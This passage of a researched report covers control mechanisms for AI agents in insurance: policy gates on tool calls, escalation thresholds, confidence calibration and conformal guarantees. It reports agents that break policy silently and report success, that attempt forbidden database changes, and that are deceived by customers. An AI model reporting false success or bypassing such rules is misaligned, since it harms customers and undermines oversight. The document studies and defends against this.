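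The policies in those tests are short. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, τ-Banking, in which the rules are spread over 698 documents. On average, a task requires information from 18.6 of them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it.

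The best model at launch in March 2026, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks. When the researchers gave the models the right documents, so that they no longer had to search, the best score was still only 39.7%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.5. Applying the rules was therefore a bigger difficulty than finding them.

Newer models score higher. Sierra later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, which passed 20.6% of tasks on all four attempts. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, lists Qwen3.8 Max first on what it calls τ³-Banking, with 51.3%. These scores are for whole multi-step conversations, and a judge that reviews one finished decision has an easier task. Still, an underwriting manual is more like the bank's 698 documents than the airline's short policy.

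Two other benchmarks from 2026 give higher figures. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 customer-management tasks in nine business areas, with scores from 64% to 84%. A system passed a task only if it met every check, including checks on records it was supposed to leave alone. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) is closer to the grocery calculation, since models have to work out taxes and benefits for 100 American households. GPT-6 Sol came first, with 95.0% of answers exactly right. The answer key comes from PolicyEngine's own software, which applies the rules as code. Although 95.0% is good for a model, an insurer that has the rule in code has no reason to accept one wrong amount in twenty.

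Roy and Singh report that underwriting recommendations complied with guidelines in 98.5% of cases when a critic reviewed them, and in 95% without one.

### Checks before an action

A correct verdict is useless if the worker agent can make the payment anyway. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to pay a claim, issue a policy or send a letter. A gate is code that sits between the agent and the tool. It reads the proposed call and the relevant records, then lets the call through or blocks it and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else.

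The easier option is to put the rule in the prompt and trust the model to follow it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) shows how this fails on the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The airline's cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists, but it doesn't check whether the fare allows cancellation, because that rule is only in the prompt. If the model overlooks the rule, the tool cancels the booking without an error message and the agent reports success. For the small model GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

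A prompt influences the model alongside everything the customer writes, and its influence can vary from run to run. A gate makes the same comparison every time, and the model can't skip it. The gate also reads the records directly. In one of the airline tasks, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while those without it did so in at most one of 16.

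*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that a rule in the prompt can't help if the model's input lacks the data needed to apply it. For example, an insurer might instruct an agent never to pay a claim under investigation for fraud. The agent can't apply this rule if the investigation flag is in a system it doesn't read, but a gate with access to that system can enforce it.

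*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolGuard, IBM's version of these gates. The table compares results with and without gates, all measured by the gates' developers.

| Test | Measure | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwerdling and colleagues: 22 airline tasks with a forbidden request | Tasks done correctly | 45.0% | 68.5% |
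| Reddy and colleagues: 50 airline tasks, GPT-4o mini | Tasks done correctly | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues: the same tasks, GPT-5.2 | Tasks done correctly | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues: airline | Database changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Yu and colleagues: retail | Database changes that broke a rule | 30.8% | 6.9% |

IBM's experiment also tested reminders. Showing the model the policy again before each action raised the share of tasks it got right in all ten attempts from 22.7% to only 27.3%, while ToolGuard raised it to 50%. The models were older, and a current model would probably make better use of a reminder. But GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates blocked it in 43 of its 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues ran that comparison only once, and the true gain could be close to zero.

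Yu and colleagues measured these violation rates on a small model with 26 billion parameters. With the gate, the agent made 116 changes to the airline database instead of 353, so part of the effect comes from the agent doing less. Its success on tasks did not fall.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that blocks agents' calls if they break a policy written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Agents without the gate made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and agents with it made none. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same policy both defined which calls were forbidden and blocked them. Any other result would have meant a software fault. The more useful finding is that task success did not change significantly when the gate gave agents the rule they had broken and a hint.

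A gate can itself be a language model, like the one in *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks proposed actions against the dialogue. Such a gate can enforce rules that code can't express, but it reintroduces the inconsistency of a language model. It also slows the system down. When Yu and colleagues built their own version, the average simulation took 74% longer.

An insurer can also make it impossible for the agent to take the action. Roy and Singh do this for binding, the step that commits the insurer to a policy. Their agents' tools can read data but can't change it. The required output format has fields for a recommendation, supporting facts and unresolved issues, but none that could trigger a binding action. No program acts on the recommendation, even if it is "Bind".

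Their workflow is also a state machine, a program that allows only listed moves from one stage to the next. A recommendation can enter the official record only after a person authorises it. If an agent wrote "the underwriter has approved this", the workflow would still be at the recommendation stage, because only the underwriter's own action can move it forward.

All of these controls can block an agent's actions, but none can make it act. ToolGuard, for example, doesn't catch an agent that fails to cancel a flight it should have cancelled. In insurance, the same gap could let an agent fail to refer a claim. Gates on tool calls also don't cover what an agent tells a customer. An agent that writes "your policy doesn't cover this" in a chat may have ended a valid claim without calling any tool, so an insurer would do well to route coverage statements through a tool with its own gate.

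A gate can also miss a violation if it runs too early. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that refers any business with more than $250,000 of losses in the last five years. The first document shows $210,000, so the gate lets the application continue to an automatic quote. A later document adds a claim for $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000. The gate has already run, so the insurer breaks its own rule even though each agent did its job correctly.

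In another of their examples, an application has four possible exceptions to the guidelines, and three or more require escalation. One agent corrects an address, another removes a duplicate loss, and a third classifies a difference in floor area as immaterial. The gate then counts one exception. These cases are invented, but they look realistic. The remedy is to recalculate the total from the original documents just before the insurer commits itself, instead of relying on a count that other agents have been editing.

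### When the translation is wrong

Code enforces what the programmer wrote, which may differ from the manual's meaning. Language models increasingly translate the written policy into code. In ToolGuard, a model first lists the rules that apply to each tool, quoting the policy document, and writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests. A model then turns the examples into tests and writes the guard code, revising it until it passes the tests or runs out of attempts. A person can review both the list and the code. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* offers ToolGuard as a component for people building agents.

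In the first step, GPT-4o, the best model overall, found 77% of the relevant passages. Its combined score for finding the right passages and avoiding wrong ones fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73 when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document. An insurer's manual also contains many rules that are irrelevant to any given action. The finished guards passed an average of 75% of hand-written tests, or 82% when people had prepared the list of rules.

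Those models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones translate better. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model wrote 16 rules from the τ²-bench airline policy in a single call, and they gave the right answer in 32 of 33 test cases. The other case failed because the model had left out a rule that stops customers from paying for a flight change with a travel certificate. Omissions like this are hard to notice because the code still runs without errors.

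Yu and colleagues' model produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer, with many duplicates. Defects would have stopped 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retailer rules from working properly. One rule would have blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools that log the customer in. Others would have required the customer's approval to look up a flight. A larger model made some of the same mistakes, including a rule that would have refused every call.

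These defects are obvious, and Yu and colleagues' software finds them by comparing each rule with the list of tools. A rule can also run without errors but misstate the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The translated rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The researchers found the mistake by replaying conversations in which an agent without gates had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

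People write bad gates as well. Reddy and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, then compared every blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation must qualify for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage charges must follow the policy | 42 | 2 | 5% |
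| Basic-economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Passenger count must not change | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, and it would have kept making errors at about that rate until somebody corrected it. The main danger of writing rules in code is that a mistake is repeated in every case it affects. A model that misreads the grocery rule will probably misread it for only some shops. But if a programmer types `total_area` where the rule needs `grocery_area`, the insurer rejects every shop with a grocery section that has 5,000 square feet or more in total, however small that section is, and gives the same plausible reason each time.

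If the worker and the judge both call the same faulty code, they will always agree, and the judge will never catch that error. It would be safer for someone who has not seen the code to write test cases from the original manual, including one for a shop with exactly 5,000 square feet of grocery space, which "below 5,000" excludes.

The same consistency makes the error easier to fix. The insurer can correct one line, rerun the old applications and find every shop it wrongly turned away. It can also test a new rule on past human decisions before using it. Testing on approved cases shows whether the rule blocks too much, and testing on refused ones shows whether it lets too much through.

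### Insurance contracts as code

Insurers can apply the same idea to the policy wording. CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal technology, works on "computable" insurance contracts, whose terms a computer can apply. Logical English is one way to write such terms. It is a restricted form of English that people can read and a computer can run as a logic program. In that style, part of the burst-pipe policy might look like this:

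> the insurer covers a loss if
> the loss happens during the policy period
> and the loss is a sudden escape of water
> and it is not the case that an exclusion applies to the loss.

A program can compare the dates, subtract the deductible and show which condition failed, but it can't tell whether the water escaped suddenly. A person or a model has to supply that fact, so this is another hybrid. The program still lets the homeowner and the insurer see exactly which condition they disagree about.

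Translating an existing contract into code is riskier than translating an underwriting manual, because the customer is normally entitled to what the signed policy promises, even if the code differs. When the code differs from the manual, the insurer can decide which of them it meant. An insurer that drafts a new contract in words and code together can at least look for differences before selling it.

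### Vague terms, exceptions, conflicts and changes

**Vague terms.** Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the current records and the proposed action. This excludes rules that depend on words such as "sudden", "adequate" or "material". In company rules, the insurer can often replace the vague word with a number. In one example from Kurady and colleagues, a difference in floor area is immaterial if it is within 5%. The insurer can't make that change to a policy it has already sold, but a model can gather the evidence for each reading of the word. The judge should escalate the case if the readings lead to different decisions.

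One clause in the guidebook from Richardson and colleagues excludes restaurants that earn more than half their revenue from alcohol, unless the policy has a liquor-liability rider (an add-on that covers harm caused by drunk customers). A programmer can easily handle this exception in code by adding a second condition, but has to remember to do so. A model that reads the rules can miss the exception if it receives only parts of the guidebook. The system in that experiment cut the guidebook into overlapping pieces of 1,000 characters and retrieved the pieces that seemed most relevant. If an exception is a page away from its rule, the model may get one without the other.

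Two rules in the same guidebook can conflict. Suppose a 3,000-square-foot grocery shares its building with a manufacturer that the insurer won't cover. The floor-area rule allows the grocery, but another rule requires referral unless the applicant has documented that the two premises are separate. An underwriter would assume the more cautious rule applies, but code needs an explicit order of priority. When two rules in Yu and colleagues' system make contradictory demands before the same action, the software detaches both from that action. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but neither rule is then checked before the action. An insurer would be better off referring those cases.

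Automated reasoning can find such conflicts in advance. A solver is a program that takes a set of logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. An insurer could use one to search for any application that would be accepted under one rule and referred under another, and it would find a case like the 3,000-square-foot shop before a real one applied. A solver can also check a single decision, such as proving that "accept" contradicts the rules given 12,000 square feet, a half share and the 5,000 limit.

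Amazon Web Services sells a feature of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, which converts a policy into logic and tests a model's answers against it. Yu and colleagues describe several research versions. One of them, FORGE, raised the success rate on six selected airline and retail tasks from 58% to 98%, a large gain on a very small test. The proof in these systems covers only the logic, not the translation of the policy into logic. If the translator wrote 50,000 square feet instead of 5,000, the solver will prove that the 6,000-square-foot grocery is acceptable.

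When rules change, a judge that reads them can use the new guidebook as soon as someone loads it. Coded rules have to be translated and tested again, and until then the program keeps enforcing the old ones. Langflow's component can also reuse guard code it generated earlier, which saves time, but someone has to remember to regenerate it after a rule changes.

Either design also needs access to earlier versions of the rules. If the burst-pipe policy was renewed with new wording on June 1, a loss on January 14 still falls under the previous wording, even if the homeowner doesn't report it until July. The judge should use the wording in force on the date that counts under the contract, usually the date of loss, and record which version it used.

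## How does it decide which cases go to a person?

A judge agent escalates a case to a person when the case meets a trigger, which is a condition the insurer set in advance. Some triggers are based on plain facts that program code can check, such as the size of the claim. Others depend on an estimate of how likely the draft decision is to be wrong, and those estimates are often poor.

### The triggers

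| Trigger | How the burst-pipe claim might set it off |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The payment is above $5,000, or the draft refuses the claim |
| Missing decisive fact | No document shows how long the pipe had been leaking |
| Disagreement between agents | The coverage agent proposes to pay, but the fraud agent objects |
| Low confidence | The judge gives the draft a 70% chance of being right, and the insurer requires 98% |
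| Unfamiliar case | The pipe belongs to a new kind of heating system that the insurer has never had a claim for |
| Failure to finish | The judge's output is garbled, or the worker and the judge still disagree after the last permitted revision |

*NEXUS* (Jebin, 2026) proposes a similar list for an insurance system that exists only as a concept. The list includes low scores, disagreement between specialist agents, outliers and outside demands such as a regulator's.

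Fixed rules usually send cases to a person based on the amount, the proposed outcome and the line of business (the type of insurance, such as motor or health). Some of these rules come from the law. Fixed rules are crude, because a claim just over a $5,000 limit is no harder than one just under it, but they still work when the judge is confidently wrong. The line of business is a fair guide to difficulty. In *InsClaimBench*, the model Kimi-K2.6 made the right payout decision on 86.8% of motor claims but only 69.9% of medical ones.

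A missing fact should trigger escalation only if the decision depends on it and the judge has already looked for it. Unfamiliar cases need their own trigger because a model's confidence is less reliable on them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy, over repeated runs, of 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of questions and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced the gaps to 9.7 and 18.2.

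A judge's failure to finish a check is easy to overlook. If the judge's output is unreadable, badly written software may find no objection in it and let the payment through. Richardson and colleagues' underwriting system refers the application to a person whenever it can't read a model's output.

Cases where two checks disagree tend to be the hard ones. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support system for supercomputer users in which a fixed set of rules and a judge agent each diagnose why a conversation went wrong. Their diagnoses differed on 354 of 2,169 turns (16.3%), mostly where one of the two attributed the problem to the model or could not identify a cause. The judge can overturn the rules' diagnosis only in seven listed situations.

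Triggers that each refer only a few cases can add up to many referrals. If an insurer had six triggers that each caught 5% of cases, independently of one another, about 26% of all cases would go to a person. The number of referrals also depends on how many drafts are wrong. In the earlier batch of 10,000 claims, 4% of drafts were wrong and the judge flagged 8% of all claims. If half the drafts were wrong, as they might be in a test with planted errors, the same judge would flag 42.5%. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for a model that screens other agents' work, and therefore takes the error rate from real work rather than from such tests.

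### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose a review costs *r*, a wrong decision costs *w*, and the draft has a probability *p* of being wrong. If the insurer decides automatically, its expected loss is *pw*. If it escalates and the reviewer is always right, it pays *r*. It should therefore escalate when *pw* is greater than *r*, or

*p* > *r*/*w*.

If a review costs $40 and an error costs $2,000, a draft is worth reviewing when its chance of error is above 2%. A 5% chance of error means an expected loss of $100, which justifies the review, while a 1% chance means an expected loss of only $20.

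*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the probabilities are accurate. The paper expresses it as a minimum confidence of 1 − *r*/*w*, which is 98% here. It also shows that any constant bias in the model's confidence raises the expected cost. If the model overstates its confidence by three points, a 98% threshold lets through drafts with a 5% chance of error.

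The formula can check thresholds that people have set by intuition. Singh and Bhowmick's system escalates cases below a confidence of 0.80. If that score were a true probability, the threshold would be right for errors that cost $200, five times as much as a review. A mistake on a commercial policy probably costs far more. The top tier in Jebin's design starts at 90%, which implies an error cost of $400. In that tier, a person still signs off on the decision but doesn't check it again.

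The formula also explains why limits on the amount make sense. Suppose the insurer knows only that 1% of its drafts are wrong, and that an error costs the full value of the claim. It should then review every claim above $4,000, since 1% of $4,000 is $40. If it could tell which drafts were doubtful, it could pay some larger claims automatically and review some smaller ones.

**Reviewers who make mistakes.** *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the threshold for a reviewer who is right with probability *q*. At the last step, where the only choice left is to act or escalate, the rule becomes

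*p* > (1 − *q*) + *r*/*w*.

Four claims experts who worked through a sample of *InsClaimBench* made the right payout decision 96.8% of the time. With reviewers like them, the threshold rises from 2% to 5.2%. The six models in that test got 20% to 26% of payout decisions wrong, so an insurer that couldn't tell which of those decisions were wrong should send every claim to a person.

That rule treats the reviewer as someone who decides the case afresh. In practice, the reviewer often sees the draft first. If they correct a share *k* of wrong drafts and spoil a share *s* of correct ones, the insurer should escalate when

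*p* > (*r*/*w* + *s*) / (*k* + *s*).

For a reviewer who corrects 70% of wrong drafts and spoils 1% of correct ones, the threshold is 4.2%. If the reviewer corrects only 2% of wrong drafts, no draft is worth sending. The right threshold therefore depends on how many errors real reviewers catch.

**Wrongful denials.** If wrongly refusing a claim costs $10,000 and wrongly paying one costs $2,000, the threshold is 0.4% for refusals and 2% for payments. The homeowner's loss has to be part of *w*. If the insurer wrongly refuses the homeowner's $7,900 claim and the homeowner never complains, the insurer's own accounts show a saving, so a formula that includes only the insurer's costs could let refusals through without human review.

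### Pay, refuse or refer

C. K. Chow worked out the general rule in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two possible answers. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of *c*, the system should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answer no when it is below *c*, and refer the case otherwise.

In the burst pipe case, with equal error costs and *c* = 0.02, the insurer pays if the claim is more than 98% likely to be valid and refuses if it is less than 2% likely. If a wrongful refusal costs $10,000, the lower limit falls to 0.4%. The insurer can then refuse automatically only when it is almost certain the claim is invalid, so many refusals will go to a person even without a fixed rule requiring it.

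The rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case is on. Whether the true probability is 99% or 99.9% makes no difference, so confidence has to be accurate near the threshold but can be quite rough elsewhere.

The rule works badly when the probabilities are wrong. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues that showed this and proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that doesn't need exact probabilities. The designer counts how many cases the system gets right and wrong at each pair of thresholds, then picks the pair with the lowest total cost. An insurer could do the same with past claims if it knows what the right decisions were.

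Researchers call this approach selective prediction. The system answers when its confidence is high enough and abstains otherwise. Raising the confidence threshold lowers the error rate among the cases it decides, but sends more cases to people.

Learning to defer also considers how well a person would do. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju cite papers from 2018 and 2020 that developed it. Suppose a model is 90% likely to be right about each of two claims. One depends on a blurred photograph of an invoice, which a person would judge correctly 99% of the time. The other depends on a few vague words about an old leak, which a person would judge correctly 90% of the time. Selective prediction treats the claims alike, while learning to defer sends only the first to a person. This is difficult to set up because the insurer needs records of how people performed on each type of case.

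A second model can also estimate the chance that the main one is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains such a model for content moderation. The paper calculates the cost of reviews by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly pay, then chooses the cheapest escalation threshold on a set of held-out cases.

### Where does the confidence figure come from?

There are three common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. The judge can state one ("I am 80% sure"). The software can read the probability the model gave to the word "pass" as it wrote it, known as a token probability. Or the software can run the judge many times and count how often it gives the same verdict. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these are not interchangeable, because a model can have accurate token probabilities and inaccurate stated confidence, or the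 reverse.

The judge can give a **stated confidence** with its verdict, which works with any model and costs almost nothing. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) tested this on 2,700 examples in which models judged whether a text was faithful to its source, much as a fact-checking judge does. The models gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. In a second version of the prompt, Hsiao warned them that they had been overconfident before and asked them to argue both sides first. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

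| Model | Basic prompt | With the warning and both arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.2 |

The longer prompt helped every model, mostly because of the warning. But newer models were not better calibrated. GPT-5.4 had larger gaps than GPT-5.2, and Sonnet 4.6 had larger gaps than Sonnet 4.5. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, a standard part of training, can make calibration worse.

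Even a gap of 3.3 points is too large for an insurer that wants to tell a 1% chance of error from a 3% chance. These gaps are averages over the whole scale, so the gap near 98% could be smaller or larger, and an insurer would have to measure it there.

Other evidence is less favourable to using stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a research programme tested seven frontier models and classed the stated confidence of all seven as invalid. The disagreement with Hsiao may be partly due to the prompt, since Hsiao's models were given a detailed scale for choosing their number. In *AskALCF*, the judge's confidence score reflected the amount and type of evidence it had rather than how likely it was to be right. The score was often highest when the judge and the rules already agreed, so no threshold worked well for deciding when the judge should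 overrule the rules.

Before 2025, researchers usually preferred **token probabilities** to stated confidence. Hsiao found that on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence deteriorated less as the judging task became more subjective. Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. If a judge reasons at length before its verdict, the probability of that verdict may be close to 100% simply because the reasoning has already determined the next word.

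**Repeated sampling.** A judge that gives the same verdict 50 times may still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, collected by asking models each question 50 times. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

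GPT-4.1 is an old model, but Ding found similar problems in newer models in a smaller test, with ten answers to each of 48 science questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time. Opus was more consistent than Sonnet but slightly less accurate.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they can make the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got the same 15 questions wrong, and on 10 of these they chose the same wrong option. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched on about five. The answer key may be wrong for a few questions, which would make the models look worse than they are.

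These questions are far harder than reading an invoice. In Hobbs and Hinson's fact-checking test, two models that both confidently accepted a statement were almost always right. Agreement therefore seems to be good evidence for simple facts but weak evidence for difficult judgments, such as whether a leak was sudden. Repeated sampling can still save money. In a simulation, Ding stopped asking once the answers had settled on a clear majority, which used 60% fewer samples without increasing errors.

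**The judge's own record.** An insurer can look up how often people overturned similar drafts in the past, instead of relying on the model's confidence score. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) does this for cancer records, where a model works out which course of treatment each drug belongs to. Errors cluster at changes of treatment, which are often ambiguous. The method estimates how reliable each kind of answer is by counting people's earlier decisions, and needs no extra calls to the model. An insurer could similarly record how often people overturned the finding "sudden escape of water" when the only evidence was a claim form.

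This looks like the best starting point for an insurer with plenty of past cases, because it measures what the threshold should be based on. It works less well for rare types of claims, which have few past cases to count.

### Can the judge choose for itself?

The simplest design tells the judge to escalate when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight models, many of them small, choose to escalate. The tasks were to predict hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

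The models escalated at very different levels of stated accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that rate at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B still escalated most cases at the highest accuracies. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold, so an insurer that swapped one model for another could unintentionally change how often cases go to a person.

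The researchers then told the models that an error cost four times as much as a review, which makes 75% the right threshold. The share of correct choices about whether to escalate changed as follows.

| Model | No costs given | Costs given | Costs given, with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 78.8% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation made its choices almost perfect, including on a task it had not trained on. But when the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

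The model had learned the arithmetic, which one line of code can do without training. It's better to have the judge report its findings, estimate the chance of error from past cases, and let a program compare that estimate with the threshold.

### The guarantee in "Trust or Escalate"

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose a confidence threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Their judges compare two summaries or two chatbot answers and pick the one people would prefer. The user sets a tolerated disagreement rate, *α*, and the method finds a threshold *λ* such that

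P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ *λ*) ≥ 1 − *α*.

The threshold meets this condition with probability at least 1 − *δ*. In the experiments *δ* was 0.1, so up to one in ten calibration samples could, by bad luck, produce a threshold that misses the target. The method works like this:

1. Collect cases for which people's answers are known. Most of the experiments used 500.
2. Run the judge on them and record each verdict and its confidence.
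3. Start with a very high threshold. Count the judge's disagreements with people among the cases above it, and calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before that upper limit exceeds *α*.

The third step distinguishes this method from picking a threshold that did well on past cases. If a judge makes no errors on 20 cases, its true error rate could easily be 5%. For a 2% target with *δ* = 0.1, the insurer needs at least 114 cases above the threshold without an error, or 194 with one error. For the 0.4% target on refusals, it needs 575 without an error, and a small insurer may not have that many refusals to check.

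The confidence score does not have to be accurate for the guarantee to hold, but a poor score leaves more cases undecided. Jung and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probabilities from GPT-4-turbo were both off by about 22 points on one dataset. They reduced the error to 9.5 points with "simulated annotators". They gave the model a few decisions by one human annotator and had it predict that person's choice, then repeated this with examples from up to five annotators and averaged the resulting probabilities. An insurer could try this with examples from five claims handlers.

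In a test on summaries with a 90% agreement target, the method decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. An alternative that treated GPT-4-turbo's own confidence as accurate decided 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of runs.

"Escalate" in the paper's title means passing a case from a cheap model to a stronger one. People would get only the cases that no model decides, which were 44.3% of the summaries. The models are old, and stronger ones should leave fewer cases undecided.

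The guarantee covers agreement with people, so if the claims handlers who decided the calibration cases often refused valid claims, the judge can meet its target by doing the same. The guarantee also applies to the average across claims, not to each claim. Suppose the judge accepts 9,000 claims, of which 8,000 have a 0.5% chance of error and 1,000 have a 14% chance. The average is 2%, which meets the target, but each of those 1,000 claims has an expected loss of $280, so a $40 review would be well worth it.

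### Conformal methods and changes in the cases

Conformal methods also use past cases to set thresholds with guarantees. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal risk control limits the average of a chosen loss, such as the rate of wrong payments. Jung and colleagues point out that many of these methods keep the error rate on target only on average across calibration samples, while theirs limits the chance that any one sample produces a bad threshold.

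A newer method for judges, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), limits the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. It evaluates uncertain cases in a second way before abstaining, which lets it decide more cases. But it needs the model's internal scores for each word, so an insurer couldn't currently use it with Claude or the newest Gemini models that Hsiao examined.

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Conformal methods formally require exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. A hard winter could violate this condition by bringing in hundreds of claims for burst pipes at once, many in empty houses. A new product, a change of policy wording or a new type of fraud could do the same.

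Jung and colleagues tried a mild change by calibrating their method on answers from one group of chatbots and testing it on answers from another. It still met its target in more than 90% of runs. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a larger shift, towards harder questions, made a system with one overall threshold exceed its error limit in 31% to 39% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each group of questions kept errors at or near the limit.

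However, the system answered fewer questions with separate thresholds. In another of the paper's experiments, it answered 85% of questions with a single threshold but only 48% with a threshold for each subject and difficulty level. Each group has fewer calibration cases, so its threshold has to be more cautious. An insurer could reasonably start with separate thresholds for a few large groups, such as motor and medical claims.

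Two other conditions limit the guarantees. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that if a system's ordinary error rate is far above the target, any method of this kind must abstain on a large share of cases. A model that gets 20% of payout decisions wrong can't meet a 2% target while deciding most claims. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) points out that choosing which cases to decide can break exchangeability, because the chosen cases no longer look like the whole pool. For the same reason, an insurer can't calibrate only on the cases its people have reviewed if those are mostly the doubtful ones.

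*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites findings that these guarantees fail when the data changes unless someone verifies them again. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends watching for drift and recalculating the thresholds once it passes a set limit. Recalculating takes little computing, but it requires enough recent cases that people have already decided. After a big storm, it is safer to lower the payment limit and send more claims to people until those decisions are available.

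### The Brigham Young underwriting experiment

The study by Richardson and colleagues at Brigham Young University tests escalation directly on insurance cases. Its main trigger for escalation is a missing decisive fact, and it does not use a numerical confidence threshold.

The researchers used a language model to write the underwriting guidebook and 635 applications from small businesses, five for each of 127 types of business. In each set of five, one application met every rule, one openly broke a rule, and one required the reader to combine several facts, as with the grocery's floor area. The other two lacked a decisive fact, which the system could find in simulated outside data for one but could not find anywhere for the other. People checked the applications and the expected decisions for consistency. The final answers were 127 acceptances, 345 rejections and 163 referrals.

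Three pipelines then decided every application. The simplest had a single model read the application with fixed guidebook text. The second searched the guidebook for relevant passages and gave them to the model. The third used the three agents described earlier, which referred a case if the decisive fact was still missing after their searches. All three prompted the model to list missing or decisive facts along with its decision. The researchers hid the answers and scenario labels from the models.

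With GPT-5.2, the share of correct decisions was:

| Type of application (127 of each) | Single model | Guidebook search | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Needs several facts combined | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact is in the outside data | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact can't be found | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
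| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

With the much weaker GPT-4o mini, the overall scores were 73.4%, 71.5% and 85.1%, so the three-agent pipeline on this model beat GPT-5.2 working alone. Improving the procedure made more difference in this test than using a better model, though this may not hold for models released since.

With GPT-5.2, the three agents made 56 more correct decisions than the single model, and 35 of those were on applications where nobody could find the missing fact. The single model accepted or rejected 55 of these 127 applications when it should have referred them, while the three agents made that mistake on 20. The three agents also accepted all 127 applications that met the rules, so they didn't improve by simply referring everything.

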